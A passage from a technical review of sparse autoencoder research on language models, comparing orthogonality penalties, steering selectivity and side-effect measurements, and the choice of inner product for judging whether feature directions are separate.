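Each step randomly divides the 65,536 features into eight chunks of 8,192. Any two features share a chunk in about one step out of eight, far more often than in Miller and colleagues' sampling scheme. With a fixed chunk size, the computation grows in proportion to the number of features rather than its square. Training one SAE took about 10 hours on a single GPU. Applying the penalty only every fifth step, at five times the strength, gave nearly the same results with about a fifth of the extra computation.

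The two penalties also target different overlaps. Miller and colleagues' sum includes many tiny overlaps that no arrangement of so many features could remove entirely. OrtSAE concentrates on the overlap between each feature and its closest neighbour, the one an engineer is most likely to confuse it with. Its penalty uses cosines, so shrinking the feature vectors cannot lower it, but it ignores features that point in opposite directions.

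On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 70 active features, Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption and 15% less composition in OrtSAE than in a standard SAE. The average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower. They counted a feature as unique if its cosine with every feature of the other SAE was below 0.2. By this standard, 9% of OrtSAE's features were unique, compared with 1.5% of the standard SAE's. The abstract of *OrtSAE* describes this less precisely as "9% more distinct features".

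The table gives their results for layer 20 of two models. BatchTopK is the standard SAE, which lets the number of active features vary between tokens. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so a small subset of the features must also reconstruct the activation. The score in the last column measures how well switching features off removes a misleading association, such as the one between gender and profession.

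| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Cosine with nearest feature | Composition | Absorption | Removing associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma 2 2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
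| Llama 3 8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3 8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE improves on BatchTopK in every column except the first, where it loses less than one percentage point. But the fall in composition is partly a direct result of pushing the feature directions apart. The score measures how well a meta-SAE can rebuild these directions from a smaller set, which is harder when they are further apart, whatever they mean. Absorption is a more independent test because it depends on which words activate a feature.

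The Matryoshka rows show that factors other than low overlap matter too. The Matryoshka SAE's features overlap slightly more than OrtSAE's, but it has much less absorption and is better at removing associations. However, it reconstructs less accurately and takes about 50% more computation.

For isolated interventions, the most relevant comparison is RAVEL, a benchmark that changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city, and checks whether its other attributes stay the same. Korznikov and colleagues found that OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka performed equally well on it. OrtSAE's penalty had greatly increased the separation between neighbouring features but did not make edits more selective. This experiment is also cleaner in one respect, because the language model had not adapted to the dictionary.

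### Which overlaps matter

The closest thing to an outside check of orthogonality penalties is *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained OrtSAE as a baseline on the same layer of Gemma, also with 65,536 features. *C²R* credits OrtSAE with reducing absorption while preserving reconstruction, but not with solving feature splitting, in which a concept such as mathematics splits into features for algebra, geometry and so on.

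One objection to OrtSAE is that absorption is about when features are active, whereas OrtSAE acts only on decoder directions. It also penalises all the closest pairs by the same rule, so a rare feature that is still developing might get pushed away from a correct direction before it settles there.

Their own penalty looks for each feature's nearest neighbour and multiplies the squared cosine between the two by

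‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖

where ‖Zᵢ‖ is the length of the list of feature i's strengths across a batch of examples. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 in four examples. If one feature represents it every time, the sum is √4 + 0 = 2. If two features handle two examples each, it is √2 + √2, or about 2.83. Ordinary sparsity costs the same in both cases, because each example has one active feature, so it cannot discourage the split.

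Jin and colleagues report that their method produces less absorption and splitting than OrtSAE, and slightly lower overlap between neighbours. When they repeated training with five seeds at one sparsity level, it again had the lowest absorption and overlap, with narrow confidence intervals. On RAVEL, however, it only matched the standard SAE. They also warn that it may suppress legitimate features when two distinct concepts have moderately similar directions. OrtSAE has the same risk because it cannot distinguish a redundant pair of features from two real concepts that the model represents in similar directions.

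The encoder matters too. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that interference depends on how often two features are active together and on the inner product between one feature's encoder direction and the other's decoder direction. If the encoder has learned to compensate, much as dual vectors do, two decoder directions can overlap without cross-talk in the readings. Cross-talk can also occur when the decoder directions are orthogonal, if one feature's encoder direction overlaps with another feature's decoder direction.

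*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises this second kind of overlap for the general features at the top of a hierarchy. The penalty pushes each feature's encoder direction to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others. It greatly reduced the number of features that were never active, whereas Miller and colleagues' decoder penalty came with more unused features.

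Changes to the encoder cannot filter the side effects of a name swap, however, because that edit comes after encoding.

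## Measuring whether steering one concept leaves others alone

A swap that puts the right name into a solution may still change other concepts, and researchers cannot detect this by counting names. To measure isolation, they need labels for several concepts, so they can change one and check the rest.

RAVEL, the 2024 benchmark on which OrtSAE did no better than standard SAEs, measures this for facts about entities. Suppose an engineer takes the part of the activation for "Tokyo" that supposedly encodes its country and copies it into the activation for "Paris". The cause score is the share of such edits that produce the intended change, which here means the model says Paris is in Japan. The isolate score is the share of questions about other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, whose answers stay the same.

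An edit has to score well on both cause and isolate. Copying the entire activation would score near 100% on cause and near 0% on isolate, and doing nothing would give the opposite, so either would average about 50%. RAVEL also requires an assumption about which attributes depend on which. If an edit meant to change a city's country also changes its continent, RAVEL counts that as a failure, although anyone who came to believe that Paris was in Japan would also place it in Asia.

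### Sentences with four labelled concepts

Aaron Mueller and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by using concepts with no obvious causal links. They generated sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences by making random choices with fixed probabilities. Each sentence has labels for four concepts:

- **Voice:** active or passive
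- **Tense:** present or past
- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other

That makes eleven values. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. The researchers could set the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science, anywhere from 0 to 1 in the SAE training data by repeating sentences that combined them.

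The language models were Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and their weights stayed frozen. Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on the models' activations:

- **ReLU SAEs**, the older type, which penalise large scores
- **TopK SAEs**
- **SpADE**, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activation space
- **Sparse shift autoencoders**, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations

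They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn each concept from its labels. SAEs are trained without the labels, so the probes show how well a method that uses labels could do.

### What the features encode

Before steering anything, the researchers measured how well the features matched the concepts. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) first finds, for each concept, the feature f̂ⱼ whose activation correlates most strongly with it in the training data. It then averages these correlations on the test set:

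MCC = (1/n) × (corr(f̂₁, z₁) + … + corr(f̂ₙ, zₙ))

Here zⱼ is the label of concept j. A concept with several values gets one yes-or-no label per value. An MCC of 1 means that each concept has a feature that tracks it exactly, up to order and scale.

Probes scored well above the SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. TopK and sparse shift autoencoders did best among the SAEs. The sparse shift autoencoders' score stayed steady as the correlation rose, whereas SpADE's began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5.

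A low MCC can have several causes, so Mueller and colleagues also used a family of scores called DCI-ES. They first trained classifiers to predict the concepts from the features and recorded how much each feature contributed to each prediction. From these contributions they calculated four scores:

- **Disentanglement** is high if a feature helps predict only one concept.
- **Completeness** is high if only one feature helps predict a concept.
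- **Informativeness** is high if the features together predict the concept accurately.
- **Explicitness** is high if a simple classifier is enough to do so.

A feature's disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its contributions, with the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four concepts, a feature scores 1 if it contributes to only one, 0.5 if it contributes equally to two, and 0 if it contributes equally to all four. Completeness applies the same calculation to the features that predict one concept.

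All the SAE types scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Classifiers generally improved little after about ten features.

Mueller and colleagues predicted from these scores that steering would be selective. They expected any failure to occur because one feature out of ten had too little effect on its own concept, not because it changed other concepts.

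### How selective is steering?

To steer a concept value, they set the feature most strongly correlated with it to five times that feature's largest activation in the training data. They also added back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors would not look like effects of steering. A probe on the model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

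Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

The sums leave out every value of the concept that i belongs to, since making a sentence past tense should make it less present tense. Selectivity is low if steering one feature changes many concepts, and independence is low if steering the features for other concepts changes this concept.

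These scores are ratios, not percentages, and can exceed 1. The denominator sums the side effects on nine values of other concepts for a tense or voice value, eight for sentiment, and seven for domain. Suppose steering the past-tense feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 4, and the nine side effects add up to 16. The selectivity is then 0.25, and the average side effect is about 1.8, or 44% of the intended effect. An increase of 1.8 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about six. If steering changed every value equally, the selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the concept.

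The table gives the results when the correlation in the SAE's training data was 0.1. The last column shows the average side effect, calculated from the mean selectivity by the same arithmetic.

| Model and SAE | Mean independence (highest) | Mean selectivity (highest) | Average side effect, as a share of the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ReLU | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 38–49% |
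| Pythia, TopK | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 13–17% |
| Pythia, sparse shift | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 38–49% |
| Gemma, ReLU | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) | 44–57% |
| Gemma, TopK | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) | 25–32% |
| Gemma, sparse shift | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) | 30–39% |

Steering raised the intended concept but also changed unrelated ones considerably, which contradicts the prediction. TopK SAEs did much better than ReLU SAEs in both models, so the side effects depend on the choice of dictionary as well as on the language model. Even so, the total side effects of the most selective TopK feature in Pythia were about as large as its intended effect.

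Correlated training data does not seem to be the main cause. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity went up in four of the six cases. It fell clearly only for TopK in Pythia, from 0.84 to 0.53.

The probes themselves could have produced the apparent side effects if, for example, the sentiment probe also responded to tense. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. But they used ordinary sentences for this check, and setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may produce activations unlike those the probes were trained on. The scores also measure what a probe detects in the final layer, and a change there may be too small to alter the generated text.

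Steering tests the network rather than the ICM principle, although Mueller and colleagues describe it as a test of the principle. If steering tense also changes sentiment, the network does not keep the two concepts separate on the route from the feature to the output. This side effect is not evidence that tense and sentiment depend on each other in the world.

### Do the effects add up?

The researchers also steered two features at once. They call two features disjoint if the combined effect on the log-odds of a value equals the sum of the separate effects:

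Δ(both features) = Δ(first feature) + Δ(second feature)

They compared the predicted and actual changes at five steering strengths, for science and for positive sentiment. The R², where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every model and SAE type in their results table.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that most pairs of features act on separate subspaces of the activation space. Additivity does not establish this, because in a linear system the effects of any two directions add, even if the directions are identical. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are only 37° apart. If a probe computes x₁ + 2x₂, adding the first direction raises its reading by 1, adding the second raises it by 2, and adding both raises it by 3.

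Orthogonal feature directions do not guarantee additivity either, because a later layer could multiply the two features' strengths. The test therefore measures how close the network's response is to linear, without using the angles between features.

For the sparse shift autoencoders, the result follows almost entirely from the set-up. The researchers trained them on the final layer, which is also where the linear probe is applied. Nothing nonlinear happens between the edit and the probe, so the effects have to add, and the table gives an R² of 1.00 in every case. The other SAEs are near the middle of the models, so their result is an empirical finding about the layers between the edit and the probe. Even with an R² of 0.98, errors can be about 14% as large as the typical variation in the effects.

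Additivity rules out the explanation that the side effects arise only when features interact. Each feature produces its own side effects when steered alone.

If steering effects add, an engineer may be able to cancel a side effect by steering a second feature. Suppose steering feature A raises past tense by 4 and positive sentiment by 2, while steering feature B raises positive sentiment by 4 and past tense by 2. Steering A at full strength and B at minus one half would then raise past tense by 3 and leave sentiment unchanged. This is the same idea as reading overlapping features with dual vectors. The correction also requires each effect to grow in proportion to the steering strength and to be similar from one text to the next, and additivity doesn't guarantee either condition.

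### Features that detect and features that control

A feature that responds to past tense does not necessarily make a model write in the past tense. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish these roles with two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Both scores start from the top 20 tokens given by the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output.

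The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear in this list. The output score measures what happens when the feature is turned up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". It takes the highest-ranked token from the list and calculates

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

with and without steering, then subtracts the second result from the first.

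One feature in layer 8 of Gemma responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it made the model write coherently about a girl's hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the early layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third of layers had high output scores. In the middle layers, both scores tended to be low.

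They then steered the features on 50 prompts and counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all the features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. But the output score already measures whether steering promotes those 20 tokens, so features with high scores should do well on this count.

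AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores steering methods from 0 to 2, provides a more independent check. The table shows the results Arad and colleagues report for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The last two rows are from their own runs, and the others are AxBench's published figures.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
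| Steering with the difference between two groups' mean activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, AxBench's run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement from selecting features as two- to threefold, which is roughly how much their filtered SAE scores exceed AxBench's published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, so much of the gain over AxBench comes from other differences between the experiments. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about twice as high as the best SAE result.

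AxBench evaluates one concept at a time, as Mueller and colleagues point out. A method could therefore score well while changing the tense or sentiment of everything it steers.

The selectivity results may be open to objection because Mueller and colleagues chose the features that correlated best with each concept, and features that detect a concept do not necessarily control it. They also worked near the middle of Gemma, where output scores are usually low. To address this, they repeated the experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the probe's reading. The intended effects of steering became much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

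### Methods designed to identify concepts

Ordinary SAEs are not guaranteed to recover the true concepts. Two methods from 2025 provide this guarantee by using assumptions from causal representation learning.

The first is the sparse shift autoencoder, which Shruti Joshi and colleagues proposed. Consider "The team wins the match" and "The team won the match". Everything the two sentences share cancels when we subtract one activation from the other, and what remains mostly reflects the change of tense. With Δz for such a difference, the method learns an encoder r and a decoder q, both linear apart from an offset, that minimise

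the average of ‖Δz − q(r(Δz))‖²

while keeping the average sum of the absolute values in r(Δz) below a fixed limit. The limit encourages the autoencoder to explain each difference with few concept changes. As Mueller and colleagues describe the theory, sparse representations of such shifts are provably identifiable, and several concepts may change at once.

Their experiment used pairs of random sentences for training. If every concept value were equally common, the sentences in a pair would differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average, and only about 15% of pairs would differ in exactly one. The method nevertheless had some of the best MCC scores among the SAEs. Its mean selectivity was 0.29 in Pythia and 0.37 in Gemma, no better than the ReLU SAE in Pythia and below the TopK SAE in both models. Recovering concepts well was therefore not enough to make steering selective, although the comparison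 is not entirely fair because the other SAEs were in the middle layers.

The second method starts from the model's behaviour. Navita Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, give the example of a language model that has to say whether a person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to say yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants and others with medium incomes, the answer depends on whether the biography describes a man or a woman. This gives four groups of inputs with different behaviour:

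1. High-income occupations
2. Medium-income occupations, men
3. Medium-income occupations, women
4. Low-income occupations

Changing only the gender can move an input from the second group to the third, and changing only the occupation can move one from the first to the fourth. The method assumes that each concept is likewise the only difference between some pair of groups. It also assumes that the groups' log-probabilities depend linearly on the concepts, up to a shared constant.

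Training then has two goals. A small set of coordinates, computed from the model's activations, has to predict the group. For each pair of groups k and l, the learner also guesses a shift δₖₗ that changes only one coordinate, and looks for a pair of examples that satisfy

coordinates of an example in l ≈ coordinates of an example in k + δₖₗ

The researchers prove that this recovers the concepts up to order and scale if both assumptions hold. The second goal rules out mixtures of gender and occupation, because with such mixtures, changing gender alone would move several coordinates.

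On synthetic data with two or three known factors, the method achieved an MCC between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without the constraint on shifts. In the hardest case, with three factors and a dense nonlinear mixing function, it scored only slightly higher, at 0.89 against 0.86. The gap in disentanglement was much wider. The method scored at least 0.89, while the alternatives scored at most 0.54.

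These scores measure how well the method recovers factors, and scores of this kind did not predict selective steering in the grammar experiment. The synthetic data also satisfied the method's assumptions by design. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* includes a case study of when a language model refuses requests, but the true concepts are unknown, so nobody can verify the assumption about single differences.

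### Can overlap predict side effects?

None of these experiments compares the side effects of features that overlap a lot with those of features that overlap little. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, made this comparison in four unmodified language models with existing SAEs. For 300 features per model, Duan added the feature's direction to the activation at the last token of many texts and recorded two things:

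- **Stability:** how similar the change in the model's output scores was from one text to another, measured as the average absolute cosine with the mean change.
- **Collateral:** how many features in a later SAE changed by more than 0.05. Dividing this number by the size of the change in the output scores gives the collateral per unit of effect.

Duan then tried to predict these results from statistics available before steering. One statistic, decoder crowding, is the average absolute cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. In GPT-2 small, an older model, steering more crowded features changed more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This is fairly direct evidence that overlap between features causes side effects in a model not trained around its dictionary, though crowding leaves most of the variation unexplained.

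In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the strength of the feature direction's direct effect on the output scores predicted collateral better than crowding or any other single measure did.

Duan also used geometric statistics to pick some features expected to steer cleanly and others expected not to, then steered both groups on new texts.

| Model | Rank correlation between predicted and actual collateral | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted messy |
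|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.440 | 0.444 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The first column uses the raw count of changed features. The reduction in the other two columns was 13% in GPT-2 and 17% in Llama. The GPT-2 result remains significant under one of two corrections for multiple comparisons, but the Llama result is not significant after correction. The differences in Pythia and Gemma were not significant. The geometric statistics also include vector lengths, and in Llama, interventions tended to be stronger for features with longer vectors, so the predictions there do not depend only on angles.

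The weak result for Gemma matters most here because Gemma is the model that Miller and colleagues trained with their penalty. Besides a real absence of an effect, two things could explain it. Gemma's features were much less crowded, which leaves less variation for crowding to explain. The edits may also have been very small relative to Gemma's activations, since Duan added each direction once without scaling it to the model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average activation length of 772 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 35 in that of Llama 3.1 8B. These measurements come from later layers than Duan's, so they indicate only a rough difference in scale.

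Duan's definition of collateral also includes legitimate consequences, such as a later feature for wet streets responding when an engineer steers the feature for rain.

Across the groups that Duan compared, average stability was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia, but only 0.17 to 0.22 in Gemma and Llama. In these two larger models, the same edit changed the output in quite different ways from text to text, so a second feature that cancelled the edit's side effects in one text might well fail to do so in another.

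### Steering several features together

Additive changes in log-odds can still produce abrupt changes in text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%, and each of two edits lowers its log-odds by 2. Either edit alone leaves the word at 55%, still the most likely choice, but both together reduce it to 14%.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a case where edits that were harmless separately were damaging together. They studied Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, and chose three features that were active when it answered questions about what it finds fascinating. They labeled these features philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. The angles between the three feature directions ranged from 76° to 91° (cosines of 0.24, 0.11 and −0.02).

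Suppressing any one of the three features left the model able to do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup or explaining how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three at the same strength produced grammatical sentences with placeholders instead of ingredients and tools.

Three edits together change the activations more than one edit does, so the size of the change might explain the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared the joint edit with edits along random directions that distorted the activations equally. A strict test for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 completions (about 10%) after the joint edit and 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) after the random edits. The joint-edit sample is small, but the confidence intervals do not overlap.

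The finding also held in Gemma 2 2B, though the kind of damage was different. The three directions in that model were almost exactly orthogonal, so orthogonality did not prevent damage to the unrelated tasks.

In the same experiments, the effect of a single feature changed with the steering strength. Without steering, Qwen included a disclaimer about being an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning up the disclaimer feature did not raise this rate. At a moderate strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though many of these answers were partly incoherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. An engineer who tested the feature at only one strength could easily misjudge what it controls.

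Common checks on the quality of steered text can miss such damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that, in some conditions, detectors of repetition and abnormal length found no degeneration even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

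## Why separate features can still have entangled effects

The joint edit in Gemma did harm even though its three directions were nearly orthogonal. Orthogonality describes the features at one layer, but the effect of an edit also depends on how later layers process it.

### What the principle promises in a frozen network

A network with frozen weights is a structural causal model whose variables are the activations and whose assignments are all known. Steering replaces one assignment and leaves the others unchanged, so every edit satisfies the influence requirement of the ICM principle, even one that overwrites the whole activation with random numbers and makes the model write gibberish.

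Miller and colleagues state the principle for mechanisms but apply it to features. They say that altering one feature should not influence "the behavior of other features". If a feature's behaviour means the function by which it acts on later layers, this requirement is already met because the weights are frozen. If it means the feature's effect on the text, the requirement is about values, which can change while every mechanism stays fixed.

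An engineer who edits a feature wants its real consequences to follow and unrelated outputs to stay the same. This requires the network's features to depend on each other as the concepts do. Suppose one layer has three orthogonal features for rain, open umbrellas and a wet street, and earlier layers have set all three from the prompt. In the rain model, arrows lead from rain to the other two. In the network, no arrow connects features in the same layer, so turning on "rain" leaves "wet street" off. The network might then describe heavy rain falling on a dry street. This edit is too isolated because it doesn't change "wet street" when it should.

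Editing the rain feature in an earlier layer, before the network has determined the state of the street, might give the right result. The edit could also take effect through the generated text, since a model that has written "it is raining" can use this in later sentences.

An edit to a feature is correct if running the network with the edit gives the same value for every concept as changing the corresponding concept in the causal graph and working out the consequences. Research on causal abstraction studies this kind of match between a network and a simpler causal model. Testing for a match requires at least one concept that should change as a consequence of the edit and one that should not.

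### Side effects through later layers

Let h be the activation at the edited layer and F(h) the result of the later layers. A probe with direction r reads some other concept from that result. If an engineer adds δf to h, the reading changes by approximately

δ rᵀJf

where J is the Jacobian of F at h. The side effect is zero, to this approximation, if f is orthogonal to Jᵀr, the direction at the edited layer to which the later reading responds. The angle between f and the other concept's own feature does not appear in the formula.

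For example, let the features for tense and sentiment be f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1). The next layer keeps the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second, so the rows of J are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Adding 2f₁ raises the tense reading by 2 and the sentiment reading by 1, even though the features are orthogonal.

An engineer who knows J could instead add 2f₁ − f₂, which raises tense by 2 and leaves sentiment unchanged. This direction is 117° from f₂, so the isolated edit in this network is not orthogonal to the sentiment feature. Features can also overlap without interfering if later layers read them with dual vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with directions for "cat" and "happy".

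Researchers can compute rᵀJf, the gradient of a final-layer probe with respect to a feature's strength, with the same backward pass used in training. The gradient attribution in *From Isolation to Entanglement* starts from this quantity. Computing the same gradient for the other concepts' probes would estimate the side effects before steering. In 2,304 dimensions, an engineer could in principle choose a direction that leaves up to 2,303 other readings unchanged, but only for small edits to one activation.

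The correction may fail at other values of h because J depends on h. Suppose the sentiment reading is now h₂ + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3), where h₁ is the strength of tense and h₂ is the strength of sentiment. The table shows how much the sentiment reading rises when we increase only h₁.

| | Add 0.5 to tense | Add 3 to tense |
|---|---|---|
| Text with h = (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Text with h = (1, 3) | 0.5 | 3 |

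In the first text, the gradient is zero, so it predicts no side effect. This is correct for the small edit but wrong for the large one, which switches the ReLU unit on. In the second text, the unit is already on, so even a small edit has a side effect.

Such interactions seem to matter more in some cases than in others. Steering effects were nearly additive on the simple sentences Mueller and colleagues generated, which suggests that features interacted only weakly there. Duan found that the same edit's effect on the outputs of Gemma and Llama differed greatly from text to text. An engineer should therefore average the gradients over many texts and check the edit on new ones.

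### Angles depend on the inner product

Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, and the ordinary Euclidean inner product is partly arbitrary at the end of a language model. The model computes a final vector λ for the context and has an unembedding vector γ for each token. Each token's score is λᵀγ, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Now replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse. The scores stay the same:

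(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ

The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot favour one version over the other, but the angles can be very different. In the table, the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1). A readout here is the difference between the unembeddings of two words that differ only in one concept.

| | Original version | Transformed version |
|---|---|---|
| Readout for male → female | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
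| Readout for English → French | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between the readouts | 90° | 45° |
| Context vector λ | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Scores on the two readouts | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Edit to λ that changes only gender | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

In the transformed version, adding the gender readout (1, 0) to the context vector would also push the output towards French. The edit that changes only gender is (1, −1). In both versions, the gender-only edit has an inner product of zero with the French readout. This condition for isolation doesn't depend on A because the inner product is between a context vector and an unembedding. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result for an idealised model of text, in which changes to separate concepts are orthogonal across the two spaces.

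Probes and steering vectors therefore need different treatment, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers often compare the two by angle or use a probe's weights directly as an edit. Both practices are valid only with a justified choice of inner product. The difference between two groups' mean activations doesn't require this choice because it is already a displacement in activation space.

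The queries and keys in an attention layer can also change without changing the function the model computes. Their inner products determine how much information one token takes from another, and any invertible linear change to the queries can be undone in the keys. Angles between keys are therefore not properties of that function. This change does not affect the residual stream, where SAEs usually operate.

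Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network's weights are facts about that network, but argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion has to show that the angles are stable across training runs. Some properties are more robust. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), under certain conditions a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

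### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a better-justified inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and English → French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English → French and English → Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be changed to both languages at once.

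A causal inner product is one under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that the readings of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a randomly chosen word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If there are also as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, one causal inner product is

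⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. The same assumptions allow a whole family of inner products, and the researchers chose the simplest.

A does not affect this inner product, because the covariance changes along with the unembeddings. If Cov(γ) is the identity matrix in the original example, its rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1) after the transformation. The inverse then has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the readouts (1, 0) and (1, 1) are again orthogonal under this inner product. Multiplying the gender readout by this inverse gives (1, −1), the edit that changes only gender.

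Park and colleagues tested the idea on 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, pairs of words that differed in the concept lined up with a common direction much better than random pairs did. Most concepts were nearly orthogonal to one another under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were often plausible. For instance, capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

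Their interventions are more direct evidence. Adding the gender direction to the final vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. With the prompt "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen".

The near-orthogonality is weak evidence. Golechha and colleagues showed in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that categories of unrelated words also look orthogonal after this rescaling, as do joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained unembeddings gave the same pattern.

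The formula itself is partly the cause. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ amounts to whitening, which removes correlations between coordinates and spreads the unembeddings as evenly as possible. If the vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the unembeddings exactly orthogonal, and any invented grouping of words would pass the test. Real vocabularies are larger, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also concludes that this observation weakened the original evidence. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening as one way of fixing the metric, so angles after whitening also depend on that choice.

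*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) later took this criticism into account by focusing on the pairs that were not orthogonal. It examined all 28 pairs of eight European languages in three models. Most pairs with no language in common had nearly orthogonal directions, and the remaining overlaps matched known similarities between languages, a pattern that random directions would not produce. However, adding language directions shifted the log-odds of many concepts and gave only limited control over the generated text.

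This research offers only indirect support for penalising overlap in an SAE. Miller and colleagues cite it for the observation that unrelated features are nearly orthogonal in some representation space. Their penalty uses the Euclidean inner product in a middle layer, whereas Park and colleagues study the final vectors and say they do not address intermediate layers.

### Probability that leaks to other words

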